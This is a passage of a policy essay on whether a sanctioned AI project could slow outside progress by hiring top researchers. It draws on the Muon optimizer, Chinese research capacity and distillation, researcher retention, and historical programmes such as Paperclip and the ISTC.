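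If the outside community lost most of its chips, it might accumulate promising ideas faster than it could test them. The sanctioned project could read the outsiders' papers, use its own chips to test the best ideas on large models, and keep secret which ones worked. Open academic research might then help the project more than it helped the project's rivals.

### Muon

The optimizer Muon took little compute to invent but a lot to validate, and a leading company hired its main author. Its history began with nanoGPT, a simple program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy for training a small language model. Enthusiasts turned nanoGPT into an open contest. The rules, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, require entrants to train a model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s, the same hardware limit that Barnett considered.

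In October 2024 Keller Jordan set a new record with Muon, which made training 35% faster. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested a crucial piece of its mathematics, and Yuchen Jin provided most of the chip time.

Most of a network's parameters are in matrices, or grids of numbers. The older Adam optimizer and its variant AdamW adjust each number separately, whereas Muon treats the adjustment to a whole matrix as one object. Any such adjustment *G* can be written as

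*G* = *U S V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* describe a set of directions in which the matrix could change, and *S* says how large the change is in each of them. In practice a few directions dominate. Muon replaces *G* with approximately *UV*ᵀ, which makes the change about equally large in every direction. Jordan's guess is that this helps because some of the neglected directions matter for learning. Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would be slow, so Muon applies a polynomial to the matrix five times, which gets close enough and suits AI chips well.

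David Carlson and colleagues had proposed something similar to Muon for other kinds of networks in 2015. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues published a close relative of Muon in 2022, but in their best experiments it performed worse than a well-tuned ordinary optimizer. Jordan changed the order of two steps and used a much faster approximation. The earlier work suggests that someone else would eventually have found Muon, though two years passed between Tuddenham's version and Jordan's.

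The contest also makes comparisons with badly tuned baselines unlikely, because each entrant has to beat a record that other people have already worked hard to improve. Seven different researchers set the next 12 records, and all of them kept Muon.

Jordan listed whether Muon would work on a large model as an open question, and Moonshot AI answered it in 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot changed Muon to shrink the parameters slightly at each step, as AdamW does, and to adjust the size of the updates for each matrix. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That takes about 10²³ operations, or roughly a year on the contest's eight chips. Moonshot found Muon about twice as efficient as Adam, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

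Larger models brought new problems. For example, *From Muon to Gradient Clipping* (Sun, 2025) reports that Moonshot, in its public material on the much larger Kimi K2 model, warned that training with the original Muon could become extremely unstable or even collapse because of how it updated the matrices that control which words the model pays attention to. Moonshot used a modified version called MuonClip.

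People also disagreed about how much work Muon would add to training. Jordan had calculated that it would add 0.5% to the arithmetic needed to train the largest Llama 3 model. *Dion* (2025) estimated that it would add 278 days to the same training run, given how Meta had divided the work among its chips. Jordan assumed that the chips would share the extra work efficiently, whereas in the *Dion* estimate many of them repeat it. Developers who want to reduce that repetition need a large cluster to test their solutions.

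Muon seems to work well in large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using it for most of the model because it makes learning faster and more stable, and cites Jordan's work and Moonshot's. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on models of up to 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5×10²² operations per training run. Muon did at least as well throughout, and its advantage was larger when the models processed more text at each step.

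Muon improves efficiency, but by much less than outsiders would need. Wen and colleagues estimate a 1.1x gain, while Moonshot estimates 2x. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW more thoroughly, but their largest model was small, so the gain for large models could be anywhere in this range. If efficiency normally triples every year, Muon equals between one and eight months of progress. A 100-fold gain would require seven independent improvements of 2x, or nearly fifty of 1.1x.

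OpenAI later hired Jordan, but Muon remained available to everyone. PyTorch, a software library many AI researchers use, now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's. Hiring a researcher who has published a method could give the project that person's next idea, but outsiders would already have the published method.

Other people also kept improving Muon. Robert Gower, a mathematician at the Flatiron Institute in New York, recruited David Persson and Noah Amsel to find the best possible polynomial for its central calculation. According to the Simons Foundation, Persson hadn't realised that his background in classical numerical analysis could be useful in machine learning. Their method, Polar Express, became part of the record-setting entries. In the life sciences, newcomers to a field made similar contributions after a star scientist died.

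The contest record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes by August 2026, a speedup of about fivefold a year on the same eight chips. Three Yale students set one of the intermediate records, 1.35 minutes, as part of a class. The yearly speedup is much faster than the progress Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. But the contest measures time rather than operations, so it also rewards using the chips more fully, and some of the tricks probably help only with this particular small model. Even so, outsiders found improvements without getting more chips.

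Hiring Jordan may still have slowed progress outside OpenAI, since nobody knows what else Jordan would have published. OpenAI also let Jordan stay in contact with the community. Jordan was still checking contest entries in 2026, which a project worried about leaks would probably not allow. Outsiders also had Moonshot, a company that had enough chips to test Muon at scale and was willing to publish the result. If Moonshot's researchers had been inside the project too, other outsiders would still have known that Muon won speed contests, but they might have waited much longer to risk a large training run on it.

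## The Chinese research community

Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek would probably stay outside a sanctioned project led by the United States. MacAskill doesn't name China among the founding members in his plan, and Chinese researchers would then be by far the largest group outside the project. A project run jointly by the two countries, perhaps under an agreement like the one the AI Futures Project designed, could leave far fewer top researchers outside, because most of the world's best AI researchers work in one country or the other.

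### How many of the best researchers work in China

The most useful figures come from NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. In 2019 and again in 2022, the think tank MacroPolo looked up where a sample of NeurIPS authors had studied and worked. In March 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference. The table combines The Economist's results with earlier ones reported in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

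| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly half | about half |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, share who stayed there | about a third | 58% | 68% |

Conference papers may exaggerate China's strength because, as The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best researchers in America work for companies that publish little. But other measures give a similar share. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 were Chinese, up from 33 in 2021. China also produced 30 of the 95 notable models of 2025, against 50 for the United States. The same report ranks the United States first for AI talent, but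 its data for that ranking exclude China. Head counts favour China even more. The data firm Digital Science, cited by The Economist, thinks China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, though 47% of them are students.

If 37% of top researchers work in China and none of them join, the project can hire at most 63% of the world's top researchers, and only by hiring everyone outside China. In the invented example in the first section, the project hires 70% of all top researchers. If it instead hired 70% of those outside China, it would have 44% of the total, and the loss of outside research effort in the example would shrink from 21% to 13%.

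Even 13% overstates what China would lose, because Chinese companies would keep their staff and lose only what they learn from foreigners. They once learned a lot this way, since companies outside China invented nearly two-thirds of the methods that Barnett traced. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already keep much of their work secret, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. Chinese models have still stayed within months of the best ones, so secrecy would help the project less now than it would have in 2018.

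China's research community is also growing fast, which would shorten any delay. NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number of NeurIPS authors working in China grew roughly twelvefold in those six years, or by about half each year. At that rate, even if the project somehow hired away the researchers behind a fifth of China's research effort, the earlier formula gives a delay of at most six months. Author counts are a crude measure of research effort, and growth could slow, but there is no sign in these figures that the community would struggle to rebuild.

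### Researchers who moved and researchers who never left

Many Chinese-born researchers already work at the organisations from which a US-led project would recruit. A Paulson Institute study, cited by KrASIA, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. In The Economist's 2025 sample, the share was about 35%, the same as the share with a first degree from an American university. A project that excluded these researchers would lose a large part of its talent and might lead some of them to move to China.

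Most Chinese-origin AI researchers working in the US have stayed so far. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 who were at US institutions when they had papers at NeurIPS 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. But The Economist reports that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Both can be right, because newer graduates may return more often than people who settled in America years ago. The 28% may also be too high, since anyone who joins a secretive American company stops publishing and drops out of the sample.

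Ten departures in a hundred can still matter a lot. Of the ten, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to start Moonshot in 2023. But it's hard to know how much weaker Chinese AI would be if he had stayed in America, because DeepSeek got just as far under a founder who studied only in China.

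DeepSeek's staff are the best evidence that China no longer depends on foreign training. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution, looked up the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, and 145 of those (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Because the other 85 people's careers are unknown, the share among all 356 could be from 41% to 65%.

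Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and a project that wanted to slow DeepSeek would presumably approach them first. Ten of the 31 never held a post outside China. The Economist claims that none of DeepSeek-R1's core contributors had a foreign degree. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the Hoover count, because someone can work or visit abroad without taking a degree there, and the two groups may differ.

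Johnston and Zegart also report that 70% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, since people who write papers for a Chinese company usually live in China. The 87 who stayed in America are a better guide to how often people return. The finding about home-grown staff is less affected by this problem, because it shows that a leading company could fill more than half its research posts with people who had never left.

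### What Chinese researchers have invented

Chinese companies have published some original and useful methods, which developers in other countries have adopted. This suggests that the Chinese research community does more than copy, which its size alone would not show.

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in its V2 model in 2024. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text as they write. For every earlier token, each layer stores a *key*, which is used to calculate how relevant that token is, and a *value*, which holds the information to pass on. It stores a separate pair for each of many attention *heads*, which pick out different kinds of information. With long texts, these keys and values take up much of the chip's memory.

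Latent attention stores one short list of numbers, *c*, for each token in each layer. The model could multiply *c* by a matrix *U* to rebuild a head's key, but it doesn't need to. To judge relevance, it compares the key with a query *q* from the word it is working on, and

*q*ᵀ(*Uc*) = (*U*ᵀ*q*)ᵀ*c*

so it can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored *c*. A similar shortcut works for the values. Information about word order doesn't survive the shortcut, so the model stores a few extra numbers for that. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads with 128 numbers in each key and value. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while latent attention stores 576, about 57 times fewer.

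Latent attention mostly makes models cheaper to run. It does much less to reduce pretraining compute, though it helps with reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate a huge number of practice answers. Moonshot used it in Kimi K2, and the French company Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3.

GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, saves compute in training itself. An older algorithm, PPO, usually trains a second network alongside the main one. This *value model* predicts how well an answer is likely to score, so that training can reinforce answers that do better than expected. It is often as large as the main model, which makes it expensive. GRPO gets rid of it by comparing each answer with the model's other answers to the same question:

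advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right answers more likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is one reason GRPO helped a large model much more than a small one. Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3, and Mistral used a modified version for Magistral, its first reasoning model.

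The newest example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, lists four innovations behind it, including a new optimizer and a way for information to skip between layers. Another of the four, Kimi Delta Attention, replaces much of the growing store of keys and values with a grid of numbers, *M*, whose size never changes. For each new token with key *k* and value *v*, the model looks up what *M* already returns for that key and writes in only a correction:

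new *M* = *M* + β(*v* − *Mk*)*k*ᵀ

Here β controls how strong the correction is. Old information also fades at rates the model learns in training. A fixed-size grid can't store everything exactly, so Moonshot combines it with layers of full attention.

Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in 2024. If a sanctioned project had employed those researchers and kept their work secret, Moonshot would have had to invent more of the method itself. So hiring researchers in America could still slow China a little in areas where Americans publish. The effect would shrink if Chinese companies kept producing a growing share of the ideas. The project's staff could also read Moonshot's papers.

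### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese companies release most of their best models with open weights, so the gap between open-weight and closed models roughly measures how far behind those companies are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this gap as the time between each open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

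Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved K3, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, although Amazon has plenty of chips.

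Epoch AI uses its own index and gets a similar result, an average lag of four months since January 2026. But the measured lag depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model, on purpose or by accident, on questions similar to those in a public test, so the private results are probably more accurate. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. The true gap between the best Chinese and American research could easily be more than six months.

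That is still a short lag for companies with fewer chips, and hiring would have to lengthen it a lot to make much difference. How Chinese companies keep up matters more here than the exact length of the lag, because some possible explanations depend on having American models to learn from.

### How much China owes to distillation

American officials think distillation explains most of it. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and called distillation the core of their strategy. According to the agencies, the companies get around restrictions on access from China by going through resellers known as "transfer stations", and share bulk subscriptions among teams of developers. Some also try to extract the models' chains of reasoning,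 which are especially useful for training.

The agencies say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't estimate by how much. Some of the details are also puzzling. They list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but all three came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they can only have helped with later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, within about two months of K3, so its data probably affected only the last stages of K3's training. The accusations may still be true, but they don't show that distillation accounts for most of the models' capabilities.

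*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (Reuters, 2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and confirmed that distillation is common. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies with few chips because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it in training.

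Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know how the Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources, or people they worked with, had obvious reasons to favor the views they gave.

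Moonshot says K3 improved because of its new architecture, not distillation. Kimi Delta Attention partly supports this claim, since nobody could have copied the design from another model's answers. But a model can benefit from both a better architecture and distilled training data, so inventing the architecture doesn't rule out distillation.

According to She Zongming, Chinese companies released little of note for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in 2026. Many people took this as a sign that the companies couldn't progress without American models. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in late October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 53. She Zongming regards K3.1 Pro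 as a direct counterexample to the view that Chinese models owe everything to distillation.

It does count against the most extreme version of that view, since a student that outscores most of its possible teachers must be getting something from elsewhere. But Moonshot could have used data it collected before the defences improved, and nobody outside the companies knows how well those defences worked. A model can also learn different skills from different teachers and beat each of them on average.

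Distillation probably accounts for between a tenth and half of China's recent progress. Companies would be unlikely to go to so much trouble and expense for less. More than half seems unlikely because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason from its own attempts, and much of the reduction in chip use comes from methods like latent attention and GRPO. Even a tenth would matter when comparing hiring with keeping the project's models private.

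Suppose distillation accounts for a fraction *d* of China's rate of progress, and China loses access to any model worth distilling from. Its rate of progress then falls to 1 − *d* of what it was. With λ at 0.5, the project could cause the same initial slowdown by removing 1 − (1 − *d*)² of China's research effort. The last column of the table converts this share into a number of researchers, generously assuming that each of China's top 5% contributes 20 times as much as an average colleague.

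| Share of progress from distillation | Speed without it | Research effort to remove for the same slowdown | Share of China's top 5% to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| 20% | 80% | 36% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | More than all of them |

So if distillation provides only a tenth of China's progress, the project would have to hire more than a third of China's best researchers to slow that progress as much as withholding its models would. It would have to hire even more if Chinese companies kept their chips, which the table leaves out by treating people as the only input to research. The effect of hiring would also fade as new graduates arrived, but China would lack a stronger model to learn from for as long as the project kept its models private.

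To withhold its models' answers from Chinese developers, the project would have to sell nothing to the public or check its customers far more carefully than American companies do now. Chinese developers would still have the answers they had already collected and each other's open-weight models. Selling access only to approved countries might not be enough, because the transfer stations already exist to get around such restrictions. The restricted access that MacAskill's plan offers some non-member countries could therefore help China more than a successful recruitment drive would hurt it.

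## Whether one project could hire, keep and isolate most top researchers

The calculations so far assume the project can hire anyone it chooses. But researchers can decline, and those who join can later quit or tell outsiders about its work. The project probably couldn't hire most of China's researchers, so its effect on progress elsewhere depends heavily on how many of the others would accept.

### Pay and competing offers

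Money is probably the easiest part. Paying the top 1,000 researchers an average of $5 million a year, five times what most researchers at a leading company earn, would cost $5 billion a year. MacAskill notes in his plan for Forethought that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a year of salaries would add half a percent to that.

An ordinary government pay scale would not work, since most US federal salaries stop at around $200,000. MacAskill's plan avoids this by contracting the work to existing companies, which could presumably go on setting their own pay. The project could also offer researchers shares. Under the draft treaty, 23% of the equity is for sale to countries, companies and individuals other than the founding members. The companies and individuals would get profits but no votes. MacAskill doesn't suggest paying staff in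 shares, but shares in a legal monopoly on the most capable AI would tempt researchers, especially those whose employers had just lost the right to train frontier models.

The chance to start a company may be harder to compete with. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, with backing from Google's parent company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years* (2026). Four top Google researchers, including Sanjay Ghemawat, launched the company, as Kumar reported in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* (2026). It has since raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times story relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. In July the OpenAI researcher Miles Wang was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company with no name or product, as Dina reported in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI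 for a $2bn AI drug startup* (2026).

People who can raise that much on their reputations don't need the project's money. But if they refuse to join, that might not weaken the hiring argument much, because a researcher who stops working on training methods slows outside progress as much as one who joins the project. Discovery Loop aims to speed up science, and Wang's company would look for drugs, so neither seems mainly interested in cheaper ways to train models.

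Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer and co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week in June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some people then asked whether Google DeepMind could stay at the forefront. Its models had already lost the top places on leaderboards before the two left, so their departures can't have caused that. By the autumn, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. This suggests that a large lab can lose a few famous researchers without falling far behind, but the evidence is weak because much of the work on Gemini 4 may date from before they left.

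### Citizenship, security and conscience

Most top AI researchers at US institutions earned their first degree abroad. Some are now US citizens, but many are not, and the United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens. A national project that required a clearance for every job would exclude a large share of the people it was meant to hire.

The working conditions might put off other researchers. A secretive project would probably use on its own staff many of the measures that Scher lists for governments enforcing a ban on AI research, such as secure rooms without personal devices, monitoring software on work computers, and review of papers before publication. All CIA and NSA staff must take polygraph tests, though scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening.

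MacAskill expects an international project to recruit more easily than a national one. He thinks the best American researchers might also accept strict security more readily if several countries were in charge. Researchers from other countries might not want to help the United States become wholly dominant. Their governments could even threaten to ban them from working on American AI projects, but would have less reason to do so if they were members of the project. These claims are plausible but untested, and giving more governments access would create more places where secrets could leak.

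Some researchers may not want to build such systems for anyone. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe. MacAskill's project would eventually build superintelligence. Still, the worried respondents were working on AI anyway, and some might prefer a project that was in a position to pause.

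How the project begins probably matters more than any of these attitudes. Researchers recruited one at a time would each have to decide to leave a good job, but if the project took over the work of existing companies, as in MacAskill's plan, those companies' researchers would join unless they chose to quit.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 37% of the world's top 1,000 researchers work in China and stay there, and that 60% of the other 630 join. The project then gets 378 researchers. If each contributes 20 times as much as an average researcher outside the top group (the top end of the earlier range), the project has 19% of the world's research effort, instead of the 51% it would have if all 1,000 joined. With λ at 0.5 and people as the only input, outside progress falls to 90% of its old speed. If 85% of the 630 join because they were already at the right companies,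 outside progress falls to 85% of its old speed.

### Keeping them

If a tenth of those 378 people left each year and the project didn't replace them, its share would drop from 19% to 14% in three years. People who leave also take what they know to their next employer, so the project would want to keep them away from outsiders for a while.

Some AI companies already use non-compete agreements to keep staff from joining rivals. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind's agreements stopped some of its British staff from joining a rival for up to a year, while the company kept paying them. California, where many of the leading companies have their headquarters, enforces almost no such agreements, so a project there would need a special law to use them.

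A year of paid leave also protects a company better than it would protect the project. When a company's rivals are three or four months behind it, most of what a departing researcher knows is out of date after a year. If outsiders were two years behind the project, a departing researcher's knowledge would still be a year ahead of theirs when the leave ended. The further ahead the project got, the longer the paid leave would have to be.

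Leading researchers also know how much their employers need them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion inside frontier companies. Such researchers would have even more bargaining power in a project that had hired them partly to keep them from working elsewhere.

### German scientists after 1945

Governments have previously hired experts partly to deny them to rivals. In July 1945 the United States began secretly recruiting German scientists and engineers, at first with the stated aim of shortening the war against Japan. *Physicists as reparations*, in Physics Today, discusses the motives for this programme, later called Paperclip, under the headings "exploitation" and "denial". In 1949 the US government still had a top-secret list, reproduced in Physics Today, of Austrian scientists it hoped to keep from the Soviet Union.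 Paperclip and its successors brought at least 1,600 people to the United States, including Wernher von Braun, who had led development of the V-2 rocket.

In rocketry, keeping experts from a rival did not work for long. The Soviet Union took more than 2,500 German specialists by force in a single operation in October 1946. German experts helped Soviet engineers master the V-2 much sooner, but the Soviet programme made little use of them after 1947. In 1957 it put the first satellite into orbit, ahead of the United States, where von Braun worked. So the Soviet Union needed only some of the experts, and only for about two years.

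The Soviet Union also had captured rockets to study and a large state programme to work on them. Most groups outside a sanctioned project would have neither, but they could download open-weight models and papers explaining how to train them, which would be better to study than captured rockets.

Britain had a similar plan to remove 1,500 German scientists and technicians, whether or not they were willing to go. Many had already offered to work in countries such as Sweden, Switzerland and Brazil, and saw the Soviet Union as a last resort. A project that hires researchers to keep them from rivals will also spend some of its money on people who would never have helped those rivals. For example, most of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed up stayed in the United States without anyone paying them to stay away from China.

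### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) to pay these scientists for civilian research. By 2012 it had spent over $860 million supporting about 74,000 people at more than 900 institutions, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013).

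That is about $12,000 per person over eighteen years, or less than a week's pay for a typical researcher at a leading AI company. It was enough because the scientists, unlike AI researchers, had few other offers after Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes to find out whether the grants worked. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and failed, and 38% had never applied. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 21% would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The share was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among everyone else. Those with only Russian grants were also more willing to go than those with Western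 ones.

At face value, a fairly small payment halved the number of people willing to work for a hostile state. The true effect may be smaller. The scientists who won grants probably already had better connections in the West, and might have been less interested in North Korea even without the money. The survey also measured only what people said they would consider, which is very different from moving there. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the survey team into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the scientists who worried Western governments most.

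Data on what scientists actually did are poor. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that about 300 people from the former Soviet biological weapons programme had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but that nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that Russian institutes were increasingly training foreign specialists in Russia. In 1998 Russia closed one such course, for Iranian students in St Petersburg.

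The grants also paid for only part of each scientist's time. According to a 1995 government review cited in a National Academies report, most recipients still worked at weapons institutes and might have been doing weapons research on the side. A sanctioned project would have to employ people full time, as its supporters presumably intend, because paying professors a retainer to consult would achieve much less.

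The Center's yearly spending on projects fell from $74.4 million in 2003 to $26.2 million a few years later, according to Space Daily, as donors turned to other countries. Russia then signalled that it would leave, as WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* describes. The scheme could operate in Russia only while Russia allowed it, and China has no reason to let a foreign project pay its best AI researchers to stop helping Chinese companies.

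### New graduates

The US Department of Energy ran a similar programme for former Soviet weapons scientists, and auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that much of the money went to people it was not meant for. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2008) examined payments to 6,453 participants. Of these, 54% had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 15% were born in 1970 or later, too late to have done much for the Soviet programmes. One project proposed to pay 27 people and ended up paying 152.

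Officials at ten of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the money had helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. So a programme meant to reduce the danger from existing weapons scientists was helping weapons institutes hire new ones. Paying millions of dollars to anyone who reaches the top of AI could similarly lead more students to study it, and the project wouldn't be able to hire all of them.

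Even without this effect, a single round of hiring would soon matter less as the field grew. Suppose the world has 20,000 researchers, and the project hires the top 1,000, who provide 51% of the research effort. If the community then grows by half each year, as the number of NeurIPS authors working in China has, there will be 67,500 researchers after three years. If the newcomers are as good as the existing researchers, the top 5% will then number 3,375, and the project's original 1,000 recruits will provide only 15% of the total effort. To keep its 51%, the project would have to hire another 2,375 top researchers over those three years.

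That would be affordable, but the project would have to recognise the best newcomers before they had done much. It would also have to outcompete every other employer for them each year, including the companies its earlier recruits had left. The calculation somewhat exaggerates how much newcomers would contribute, because new graduates take time to become productive and would have fewer experienced people to learn from. But in the earlier model of regrowth, too, the delay from one round of hiring shrank to a few months if newcomers kept arriving as before.

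### Hiring compared with a ban

Governments could instead make the research illegal. Scher informally estimates that an international agreement with criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because researchers would fear prison and social stigma and investors would withdraw their money. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the agreement would be enforced.

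The next table compares this estimate with an unrealistically successful hiring round in which the project gets all the top 1,000 of 20,000 researchers. The last column again uses λ = 0.5 and people as the only input.

| Policy | Research effort left outside | Speed of outside progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the top 1,000, each worth 5 others | 79% | 89% |
| Hire the top 1,000, each worth 20 others | 49% | 70% |
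| Ban, at the weak end of Scher's estimate | 10% | 32% |
| Ban, at the strong end | 1% | 10% |

The project would need to hire about 16,100 of the 20,000 researchers to match even the weak end, assuming the top 1,000 are each worth 20 others. At $1 million each, this would cost about $16 billion a year, which is not absurd next to a trillion-dollar training run. But four out of five of the world's researchers would have to accept, including most of those in China.

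A ban would slow research more than hiring even if Scher's figure were far off. If the ban left 40% of the effort in place, outside progress would run at 63% of its old speed, still slower than in the better of the two hiring cases.

The advantage depends on which countries the ban covers. Scher's estimate assumes a broad agreement, which the United States and China would lead under Scher and colleagues' proposal. They think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Hiring needs no treaty, and the project could recruit people from countries that refuse to join one, if those people are willing to move. Hiring is also much less coercive. Scher warns that governments could misuse the tools for enforcing a ban to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

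Neither policy does much about a secret government project. Its researchers would have little fear of prosecution because their own state would protect them, and a rival project would have trouble finding them, let alone hiring them.

Hiring would work better alongside a ban than on its own. A ban would put thousands of skilled people out of work, and some of them would look for jobs where it didn't apply. The ISTC dealt with this problem. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, wrote that he was so desperate for work in 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. An authorized project could give AI researchers in that position a legal job in their own field. It would then be competing with unemployment or a change of career instead of with Google and OpenAI.

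### What outsiders lose when the project stops publishing

After hiring researchers, the project has to keep their discoveries inside. Most outsiders never employed these researchers, so they lose only what they used to learn from the researchers' work. Two historical studies suggest this loss can be serious.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, studies how the First World War, and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed, split Western science into two camps. The camps largely stopped reading each other's new work. Scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the other camp then published fewer papers in top journals, and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, than those whose fields had relied on research from home. This loss of productivity was twice as large for scientists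 who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

That last result supports the hiring argument, since the project would try to hide the best work. But outsiders in AI have already lost access to much of that work, because the leading companies now keep so many of their methods secret. The project could only add to this loss by hiding what those companies still publish or leak.

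During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret, in areas such as radar and synthetic materials. Daniel Gross found that the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view. They also reduced later inventions that built on it, and the affected companies shifted their patenting to other areas for years. These effects hurt a country trying to stay innovative, but they would help a project trying to slow outsiders. Most of the orders lasted only until the end of the war, which is about as long as the project would need secrecy in a race of a few years.

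### Leaks

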